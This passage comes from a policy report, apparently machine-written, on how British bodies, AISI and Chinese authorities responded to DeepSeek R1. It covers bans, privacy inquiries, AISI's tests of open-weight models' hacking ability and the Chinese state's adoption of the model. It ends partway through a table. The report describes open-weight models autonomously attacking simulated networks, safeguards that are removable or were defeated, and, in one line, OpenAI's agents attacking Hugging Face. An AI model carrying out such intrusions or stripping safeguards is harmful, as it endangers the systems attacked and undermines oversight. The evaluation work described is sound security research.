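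MPs tried again in March, asking departments whether they had banned DeepSeek. Oppong-Asare repeated the general policy (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2025), as did Catherine West for the Foreign Office (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2025). Maria Eagle added that the Ministry of Defence did "not comment on specific details" (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2025). When an MP asked the Home Office to adopt a ban, Johnson also gave the standard wording (Parallel Parliament, *Home Office*, 2025).

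There are reasonable grounds for such caution. Publishing a list of what government computers block gives attackers useful information, and a named ban could also have annoyed China. But the refusal left Parliament unable to tell whether departments had rejected DeepSeek or never considered it.

In response to a freedom-of-information request, the Scottish Government similarly said that its general guidance on generative AI covered DeepSeek (*Information on Deepseek use*, 2025). It withheld some of its correspondence, partly on national security grounds.

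### The comparison with TikTok

The government had been much more direct about TikTok, another Chinese-owned app. On 16 March 2023 Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister in the previous Conservative government, told MPs that he had asked cyber-security experts to review the risks of certain third-party apps, particularly TikTok, on government devices (Dowden, 2023, *Oliver Dowden*). Two days earlier the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, had revealed that the NCSC was reviewing the app, according to Silicon UK's *TikTok Banned From UK Government Phones*.

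Dowden banned TikTok from official devices in all ministerial and non-ministerial departments. He called the ban "a precautionary move" and said it did not apply to personal devices or the public (The Independent's *TikTok banned from UK government devices, Oliver Dowden announces*). At the same time, he limited all government devices to a list of pre-approved apps, a rule some departments already had (PoliticsHome's *TikTok Banned On Government Devices In New Security Rules*).

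Because of that list, ministers in 2025 had less need to ban DeepSeek by name than Dowden had to ban TikTok, which officials already had on their phones. Still, Dowden chose to name TikTok even as he introduced a list that could have excluded it. He also explained the decision to MPs, who could question him about it, whereas the Cabinet Office responded to DeepSeek only by stating its general policy.

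### The ban at Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) manages payments to more than 20 million people, so its staff handle a lot of sensitive personal data. In February 2024 it barred them from using public AI tools such as ChatGPT for work or on its devices. It reversed that policy in spring 2025, according to *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* (Trendall, 16 May 2025). Staff could now use AI tools for official business, but they "must not attempt to access DeepSeek AI on DWP devices". Trendall concluded that DWP appeared to be the first British department to ban DeepSeek explicitly.

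DWP therefore banned DeepSeek as part of relaxing its rules on chatbots. It had no reason to single out DeepSeek while it barred every public chatbot, but once it let staff use online tools, it had to say which ones were still banned. This may also explain why departments with stricter general rules did not publish their own bans.

DWP probably did not decide on the explicit ban in the first weeks after R1's release. The first version of its AI security policy, published on 20 February 2025, does not mention DeepSeek. A log on DWP's (2018) page for suppliers lists new versions of that policy on 14 April, 25 April and 7 May, and a new acceptable use policy on 25 April. It does not show which version added the ban.

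DWP did not publish a reason for singling out DeepSeek. A spokesperson told Trendall only that the department was restricting "some capabilities to ensure safe use". The department's other rules mainly protect personal data, sensitive documents and unpublished code, so data security is the most likely reason.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) still bans DeepSeek. The ban appears in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated on 9 April 2026, and its *Acceptable Use policy*, updated on 14 January 2026, bars both DeepSeek and TikTok. Staff can be dismissed for breaking the rules, but can apply for an exception if they have a business case. The AI policy lists DWP's chief security officer as its "accountable owner". No minister named anyone as clearly responsible for the risks of the model itself.

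Unlike the Czech cyber-security agency, DWP did not say whether its ban covers copies of R1 that run without a connection to DeepSeek. Its separate rules for suppliers do not mention DeepSeek. A supplier must tell DWP which AI tools it uses and get approval before it puts personal data into them, but DWP has not published a general ban on building a product with DeepSeek's weights.

### The Information Commissioner's Office

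The ICO enforces the UK's version of the GDPR and can order a company to change how it handles personal data or stop handling it, much as the Garante did in Italy. LexisNexis (2025) reported on 29 January, the day before the Garante issued its order, that the ICO had urged caution over transparency and users' rights.

On 31 January someone asked the ICO for copies of any requests it had sent DeepSeek about the company's legal basis for using personal data to train AI, or about the company's assessments of the privacy risks. The ICO replied on 19 February that it had not contacted DeepSeek on either subject by the date of the request (ICO, 2025), which does not rule out contact about something else. Italy's Garante had asked DeepSeek about its legal basis on 28 January, three days before the request.

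The ICO eventually wrote to DeepSeek to ask how it protected UK residents' data, as Hersey (2025) reported on 24 February in *DeepSeek under scrutiny by UK privacy watchdog over data concerns*. Hersey and Decision Marketing, in *ICO seeks answers from DeepSeek as privacy fears grow*, both called this an investigation. But the ICO spokesperson whom Decision Marketing quoted confirmed only a request for information and continued monitoring, and added that the ICO would "not shy away from taking action" against organisations that broke the law.

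The ICO does not appear to have published DeepSeek's reply or any decision on the case. It was more open about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. On 3 February 2026 the ICO announced formal investigations into X and xAI over Grok's use of personal data and its potential to produce harmful sexualised images (ICO, 2026). People had reportedly used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. DeepSeek's case involved no comparable reports of harm to identifiable people in the UK, which may be one reason the ICO was slower to act.

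The ICO would also have struggled to use the Berlin commissioner's argument about data transfers. Its guidance, like the EDPB's, does not treat users sending their data straight to a company as a transfer, according to Global Relay's *DeepSeek and personal data transfers to China*. The ICO could still have relied on other grounds that the Garante used, such as DeepSeek's poor privacy policy.

### Division of labour or missing ownership

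It is normal for several parts of government to deal with one company. The Cabinet Office sets rules for official information, DWP runs its own computers, and the ICO protects personal data. MPs also influenced who answered by sending almost identical questions to several departments. The replies were so similar that someone had probably agreed the wording centrally. On this view, the government had a body responsible for each problem and saw no need to make one responsible for DeepSeek as a whole.

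That explanation works well for government information, because departments had rules and people to enforce them, even if ministers would not discuss the details. It also works fairly well for the public's data, since the ICO had the duty and the power to act, though it was slow to do so.

Calling DeepSeek "a personal choice" is less convincing as a response to what someone might do with R1's weights. It makes no sense for a cyber-attack, because the victim has no say in which model the attacker uses. DSIT, the department that answered on national security, pointed to AISI, which could test a model but not restrict one. The NCSC could also assess the technology, but it is an advisory body and does not appear to have published an assessment of DeepSeek. No minister named a body that would have to decide what to do if either organisation found a serious danger.

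This evidence is limited because most of the questions were about bans and data, so ministers had little reason to discuss weapons or hacking. The government may also have had a private plan, since Kyle had said that AISI's results would stay confidential. But the government did not tell Parliament who was responsible for acting on those results, even when a peer asked directly about national security.

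### Changes since 2025

The government does not appear to have introduced a general ban on DeepSeek or other Chinese models since then, but its explanation of the risks has become more precise. In December 2025 the DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan answered a parliamentary question about the spread of open-source Chinese AI. He said that open models encouraged innovation and competition, but that malicious actors could remove their safeguards and adapt them for harmful purposes (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The ministers who answered questions about DeepSeek in early 2025 had not mentioned this danger.

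Narayan advised people and businesses to consider whether they trusted "the organisation hosting the model". This is better advice than Chapman's because it distinguishes the company that runs a model from the one that developed it. But it doesn't address the risk that someone will host the model privately to misuse it. For that risk, Narayan, like Vallance, referred to AISI's testing.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and gave Narayan a seat at cabinet meetings as minister for AI, according to The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. Narayan had previously been a junior minister responsible for AISI, online safety, semiconductors and intellectual property, as the government's page *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)* shows. According to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka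 Narayan MP*, he now oversees AISI and the use of AI in the public sector from the Cabinet Office, and general AI policy from the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

One minister is now responsible for both model testing and any resulting policy, and he is senior enough to raise problems in cabinet. But the change did not by itself give him or AISI power to restrict a model. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asks what rules require companies to report such incidents, and whether the government still thinks voluntary commitments from AI developers are enough or is considering new legal requirements.

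## What the UK AI Security Institute tested

According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Vallance answered a question about DeepSeek and national security on 26 February 2025 with a single sentence about AISI's testing of advanced systems, open or closed. His answer included no finding on DeepSeek.

Vallance was repeating the instruction from the Munich speech of 14 February. Kyle (2025) had restated it on 24 February in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. So AISI had had less than two weeks to act on it. It eventually published results for a DeepSeek model in July 2026, but the model was V4-Pro, not R1.

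### The new name and the remit

The government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Kyle changed "Safety" to "Security" in his Munich speech. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published the same day, says the new name reflects a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

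The announcement excluded bias and freedom of speech, so R1's censorship of topics such as Tiananmen was outside AISI's remit. The privacy of the app's users was already the ICO's responsibility. That left AISI, the British body with the remit closest to frontier AI risk, with the dangers that a downloaded copy of R1 might pose. Kyle included loss of control among these dangers, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which warned that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

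### Access to models, and what follows a test

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and it cannot order a company to delay or withdraw one. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, adds that nothing guarantees any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

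In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days, during which the British government had no law it could use to insist on access. Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that testing had resumed and included Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

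Nobody could have withheld R1 from AISI in this way, because the institute's staff could download the weights. They could also examine the model's internal workings, which some safety research requires and a developer's paid service does not allow.

Open weights make it much harder to fix the weaknesses a test finds. When AISI finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, it can tell the developer, who can improve them for every user. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. AISI links this kind of progress to extra layers of protection that several companies had added, though it does not show how much of the improvement came from its own advice.

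The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that other people hold, and those people can remove the safeguards cheaply. If AISI had warned DeepSeek about R1, DeepSeek could have improved its own chatbot and its next model, but not the copies already in circulation. AISI does not appear to have announced any testing arrangement with the company.

AISI has also published an overview of ways to monitor and reduce the risks of open-weight models, with ratings that it describes as its researchers' best guesses. One method, available only to the developer before release, is to remove certain harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous knowledge. AISI reports early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but does not yet know how effective it is in practice.

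### No published result for R1

AISI does not appear to have published any test result that names R1. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, including some open models. R1 may be among them, but AISI chose not to identify models or companies in the report.

The report does include a measurement of uplift, which the public tests of R1 lacked. AISI asked people without relevant expertise to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not the same as probability. If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of a little over half in the other group.

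AISI first saw models write feasible instructions for such experiments in late 2024, shortly before DeepSeek released R1. It estimated from other organisations' data that by late 2025 open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. R1 could therefore have been able to write such instructions or have fallen just short, and the published results do not show which.

AISI had reasons not to name the models. Announcing that a particular downloadable model was good at virology would help anyone looking for such a model, and Kyle had said in Munich that the government would share test results with allies but not the public. But the American institute, CAISI, published results for R1 by name after running the downloaded weights (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). AISI could at least have published similar results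 on R1's safeguards and hacking ability without revealing much new information.

### The first public comparison, July 2026

On 17 July 2026 the institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. The institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because both were candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when they came out.

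AISI first gave the models 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. A model has to plan and carry out the whole sequence by itself. AISI ran each model ten times and measured how far it got on average.

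| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on the 70 tasks | Anthropic's Opus 4.5, five months older | Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, four months older |
| Progress in the 32-step attack | Less than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, seven months older | About the same as Opus 4.5, almost seven months older |
| Cost of one full-length attack run | $1.19 | $46 |
| Cost per task, on tasks that both it and its closed counterpart always solved | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 |

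AISI summarised the gap for the two models as four to seven months. Both ends of that range come from GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on the narrow tasks and almost seven on the simulated attack. The range is too favourable to DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did worse in the attack than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best closed models at hacking even at its release. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on this test, which is closer to CAISI's estimate of about eight months for its overall ability.

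AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. The results also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well there might fail against a properly defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns against using these results to draw conclusions about abilities in other areas, such as biology.

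#### The comparison with 2025

AISI had found a larger gap, of six to ten months, in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It probably tested R1, which was released that January and was the best-known open-weight model of early 2025, but it does not name any of the models behind the earlier figure.

The missing names make it hard to judge how much the gap narrowed. The earlier range of six to ten months overlaps with the newer range of four to seven months, which is based on two models. AISI says only that the earlier tests were similar to the later ones. The gap probably shrank, but these figures are not enough to establish a steady trend.

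The comparison also leaves out the latest progress by closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Both open-weight models matched systems from February 2026 or earlier. AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April gains.

#### Price and safeguards

A full-length attack run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, as much as about 70 runs with V4-Pro. AISI based these figures on developers' advertised prices, though it ran the open-weight models through other providers. Costs would also differ for someone running the weights on their own machines. Cheap runs help an attacker if the model's failures are partly due to chance, because the attacker can keep trying, but they help much less if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

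The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). AISI concluded that publishing the weights of a highly capable hacking model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It presented the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models.

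### The joint test of Kimi K3

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI had intended to test the model after the weights were published, but instead it ran a joint evaluation with its American counterpart, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the two institutes ran only a selection of their tests.

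ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result in this test is running any code the attacker wants on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

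K3 did better in the 32-step network attack, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so K3's lower scores do not mean it would be less helpful to an ordinary user with bad intentions.

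A one-in-ten success rate would matter for a model that people can run as often as they like, because ten independent runs would give an attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success. The one-in-ten estimate is very uncertain, though, because a single success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to above 40%.

The Decoder suggests that K3's results were uneven because Moonshot trained it on the answers of an Anthropic model, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught K3 much less about hacking than about other subjects. If that is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. The test results fit this explanation but do not show that it is correct, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking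 tasks.

The evaluation took place before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, so a warning could still have affected the release. But the institutes made no recommendation about whether Moonshot should publish them, and neither had the power to stop it.

### The closed frontier moves on

By December 2026 AISI had moved to a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, in which it had not deliberately planted a route for attackers. It tested three closed OpenAI models with their hacking safeguards disabled, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models took control of their target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. In July GPT-5.6 Sol had performed best in the 32-step attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models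 now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network again had no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC called the result a significant step up, but said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

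OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI is cautious about whether open models will keep up with the latest gains.

### Who would act on a finding

AISI passes its findings to AI companies, national security partners and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A company with a closed model can respond by strengthening its safeguards or restricting access. Once an open-weight model is released, the findings are most useful to the people who defend likely targets. The NCSC has used AISI's results to urge British organisations to improve their security.

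In October 2026 Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to look at how serious AI incidents could be reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further and asked for a law in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The MPs also listed weak safeguards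 for irreversible releases as a separate gap.

Such a regulator would still have little power over DeepSeek's decision to publish weights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, both open and closed.

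## How the Chinese state promoted DeepSeek

DeepSeek's headquarters and staff are in China, so Chinese authorities had more power over the company than any European or British body. In the weeks after R1's release, officials there mostly praised the model and began using it. The Chinese think tank Zhiding counted 72 provincial and city governments that had deployed DeepSeek by early March 2025 (cited in Thome, 2025, *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*). Several ran R1's weights on their own networks. European privacy regulators had focused on DeepSeek's app and website and taken no action on the weights.

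### Liang Wenfeng's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025) confirms that Li had invited experts and entrepreneurs to comment on the draft Government Work Report, the premier's annual policy statement to the legislature. Liang was one of nine people Li asked to speak, according to Business Recorder. According to Geopolitechs, he was the only guest from a company that builds large language models. The others included bank executives, a robotics expert and a world champion gymnast.

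DeepSeek released R1 at around noon that day, so Li's invitation cannot have been a reaction to its success. It may have been a response to V3, which DeepSeek had published in December. Li was also asking Liang for advice on a policy document, not telling anyone to use his product. But the state broadcaster CCTV showed Liang speaking at the meeting, so officials across the country could see that the premier had chosen DeepSeek.

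Four weeks later, on 17 February, Liang attended a meeting between President Xi Jinping and the heads of private companies. Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025) records that Li also attended. According to Fortune (2025), six executives spoke, including those of Huawei, BYD and Xiaomi, but Liang did not. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) singled him out in its footage as the founder of "the latest rising AI star". Fortune reported that analysts saw the meeting as a symbolic end to the government's crackdown on technology companies. Liang's attendance was therefore a sign of favour to private business as well as to DeepSeek.

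### What cities and districts used R1 for

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, was one of the first local governments to use R1 for official work. Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) reported on 10 February that the district had installed the model on its government extranet, a private network for official bodies, and opened it to every department. The system supports more than 20,000 civil servants, according to China Daily. Longgang had already launched 34 AI applications since 2024 using other Chinese models. On 16 February Shenzhen extended R1 services to all its city agencies, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025).

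Guangzhou also put a DeepSeek model on its extranet. Officials expected it to help residents find policy information and to speed up paperwork, according to China Daily's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (2025). The city upgraded its complaints hotline with DeepSeek and other new technologies. It said that average waiting times fell by 43% and that the system now directed 97% of calls correctly, but these figures do not show how much DeepSeek contributed.

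Liaoning province connected DeepSeek to its 12345 hotline, the number residents across China call with non-emergency complaints and questions. The model was to analyse the calls, draft answers to common questions and suggest how staff should respond. Global Times' *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* (2025) says the province expected to organise data 20 times as efficiently as by hand.

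Other uses ranged from trivial to serious. Futian, another Shenzhen district, announced 70 "AI employees" built on R1, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees and first national AI goverance regulations* (2025). The district advertised that they corrected document formatting with over 95% accuracy. Beijing's city government introduced an "AI civil servant" on 4 March to answer companies' questions about registration and forms. Thome reports that Guiyang added DeepSeek to its emergency dispatch system, where it could recommend first aid and a wrong answer could be fatal.

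#### The instruction to consult DeepSeek on decisions

On 15 February, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, attended a training session on DeepSeek led by a professor from Tsinghua University. An Wei, the city's Communist Party secretary, called on all of them to master AI models like DeepSeek and use them to help make decisions. The party's local research office gave staff a manual that described the AI as "an adviser and assistant" to the party committee, according to TRT World's *China adopts DeepSeek artificial intelligence in local governments, ports*. Officials in Laibin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi, told their staff to "embrace and learn new technologies" and use DeepSeek.

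According to TRT World, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, claimed this was the first time Chinese officials had been asked to use a particular AI model when making decisions. Earlier policy had promoted AI in general, and a system such as Guangzhou's hotline does a fixed task that managers have chosen. Zhengzhou's party secretary instead told officials to consult a specific company's model about their own work.

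The claim is plausible but hard to check, because ruling out an earlier case would mean searching the internal instructions of hundreds of cities. An also spoke of models "like DeepSeek", which left officials free to choose another, but DeepSeek was the only model he named.

### State firms, hospitals and universities

By 24 February, more than 20 of the large companies owned by China's central government had connected DeepSeek to their systems, according to Global Times' *China's central SOEs forge ahead 'AI+' transformation* (2025). Asia Times lists the oil companies Sinopec, PetroChina and CNOOC among them, along with nuclear and electricity companies. Sinopec planned to use the model's programming ability for oil-field development and chemical research. The carmaker Dongfeng wanted its vehicles to understand spoken commands better. At China General Nuclear Power, DeepSeek was one of several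 models that staff could choose on the company's AI platform.

Hospitals adopted DeepSeek even faster. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, reports 58 DeepSeek systems in 48 of China's top 100 hospitals, based on a search of the hospitals' websites and social media accounts in May and June 2025. The first hospital announced its system on 10 February, and 37 had one within a month. R1 was the most common version, and most hospitals ran a private copy. They used it mainly to help doctors with diagnosis and treatment.

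*DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (Chen and Miao, 2025) gives a higher total of nearly 90 because its count was not restricted to the top 100. It also reports that the systems increased the efficiency of patient follow-up 40-fold. Such gains need independent checking, since Jiang and colleagues found that hospitals tended to report better performance and fewer risks than the research did.

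Universities also installed R1. City University of Hong Kong offered its own copy to all students and staff from 7 February (Man, 2025, *CityUHK Launches DeepSeek R1 AI on Campus*). Microsoft and Aleph Alpha had adopted R1 without encouragement from the Chinese state, so the university did not need such encouragement to do the same.

### The military

The Chinese armed forces publish some of their requests for equipment on a procurement website. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of requests over six months that specifically asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The site carries about 25,000 notices a day, so these requests are a tiny share of the total. Reuters saw a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Those few documents suggest that military buyers preferred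 DeepSeek to its main Chinese competitor, but they are little guide to how widely the forces use AI.

ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 procurement notice from a military unit in Anhui province. The unit wanted a cyber range, a simulated network for training, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The notice does not show that R1 could do these things.

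The other military evidence has similar limits. In February 2025, the state arms company Norinco unveiled a self-driving support vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the researchers' claim or determine whether suppliers had built all the products in the documents it reviewed.

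A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders alone do not prove this, because R1's licence lets a military supplier build on the model without DeepSeek's involvement. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

### How much the central government ordered

In early 2025, lower levels of the Chinese state chose DeepSeek, while the central government's known actions mostly encouraged AI in general. When Thome published her analysis on 28 March 2025, the central government had not said whether it would adopt DeepSeek itself.

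| Who acted | What they did | Whether they singled out DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang and Xi Jinping | Invited Liang to meetings on policy and private business | Yes, as a guest, with no known instruction to use its models |
| National Supercomputing Network, a science ministry project | Offered DeepSeek's models online | Yes, among hundreds of other applications, data sets and services |
| The commission that oversees central state firms | Told the firms to give AI priority in their plans and invest more | No |
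| Party leaders in cities such as Zhengzhou | Told officials to learn and use AI models | Yes, by name |
| Local governments, state firms and hospitals | Installed the models | Yes |

The dates also suggest that adoption did not begin with a single order from the top. By 17 February, the day of Xi's meeting, at least eight cities had announced that they were using DeepSeek, and Zhengzhou had trained its officials. The chemicals company Sinochem announced its use of DeepSeek on 13 February, six days before the commission that oversees the central state firms held its meeting on AI.

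Local governments also seem to have been competing. Longgang was the first government body in Shenzhen to install R1, Shenzhen claimed to be the first city in Guangdong to offer it to all its agencies, and Futian said its rules for AI employees were the first of their kind in China. Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so they have a reason to be early and visible in carrying out whatever the leadership favours. Adopting R1 was an easy way to do this, because the model was free, the premier had noticed it, and it was attracting international attention.

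Announcements made for this purpose can exaggerate. Three weeks after R1's release, Ningbo-Zhoushan Port reported using it to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals at its gates. R1 processes only text, so other software must have been reading the camera images. Zhiding's count of 72 governments is therefore better evidence of how many wanted to publicise their use of DeepSeek than of how much work the model did.

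One could reasonably argue that the central leadership played a stronger role. It controls the state media that celebrated each new installation, and it can give instructions without publishing them. It had already launched an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy, and Li's Government Work Report in March 2025 promised to support the "extensive application" of large models. Thome treats the report as a signal to deploy DeepSeek across the country, but the passages she quotes concern large models in general and do not mention the company.

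Later guidelines for government offices make it less likely that the state secretly favoured DeepSeek. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. They encourage offices at every level to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but recommend no particular model or provider. They also warn against indiscriminate adoption and urge lower-level governments to use the same systems as the governments above them, evidently because the central government wanted fewer local experiments.

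The south-eastern city of Xiamen published a list of more than 100 possible uses of AI and recommended DeepSeek for only a few of them, according to CSET. Most were harmless, such as finding mistakes in paperwork or helping teachers to mark homework, but several, mainly from district governments, would support surveillance.

The evidence suggests that the central government made its enthusiasm for AI clear, and that local officials chose to show theirs by adopting DeepSeek. If Beijing had ordered the whole state to use R1, the body that gave the order would have been the obvious one to answer for the model's faults. But each city, company and hospital made its own decision, so no single body is obviously responsible.

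### Doubts inside China

In February 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's leading research body, raised concerns about the accuracy, efficiency and security of AI in government. According to Thome, they argued that officials should first establish whether they needed AI and could afford it, then strengthen data protection and arrange proper oversight and maintenance. Shenzhen's government seems to have expected similar concerns from residents, and assured them that it had tested the model rigorously and that human staff would remain available around the clock.

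The hospitals gave the public little reason for such confidence. Of the 58 systems that Jiang and colleagues found, hospitals clearly stated that they had assessed 21 before use, and reported any results for only 13. Only five hospital announcements identified possible risks and ways to deal with them, and none explained how the hospital had carried out its assessment. Some hospitals may have run good tests without publishing them, but patients and other doctors had no way to know.

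Jiang and colleagues, who work at universities and a hospital in China, warned that the systems could endanger patients. They listed risks including invented facts, unsuitable recommendations and doctors relying too much on the model. They called for China's existing rules to cover the organisations that adapt and use a model, as well as its developer. Wong Tien Yin, a medical researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Wire China that unchecked use could cause misdiagnoses and "tragic accidents". He feared the resulting loss of trust would set medical AI back by years.

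Some military researchers were sceptical too. Experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy judged R1 too large for small drones and other vehicles. They found the "more compact" V3 better suited, according to Cheung and Lau, but warned that it reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The size comparison is puzzling because R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters. The researchers may have meant the smaller distilled models, or the extra computation that R1's long chains of thought require.

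Other analysts worried that open-source software could expose code, leak data or help an enemy manipulate the system. They also feared that commanders would no longer be able to question a model's reasoning, which would make it harder to say who was responsible for a decision to kill. DeepSeek's supporters in the military wanted to add security checks rather than abandon the model.

These critics worried about people relying on a model that makes mistakes, and said less about frontier AI risk. The Chinese bodies that could regulate DeepSeek had some rules that touched on misuse, but the officials who promoted the model had different jobs and judged it as a tool.

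### The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, made the spread of AI a national goal with deadlines. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) is a translation of the council's instructions to every provincial government and ministry. Such "opinions" set out policy that lower bodies must turn into their own plans.

The State Council wanted to combine AI with six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set these targets:

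| Year | Target |
|---|---|
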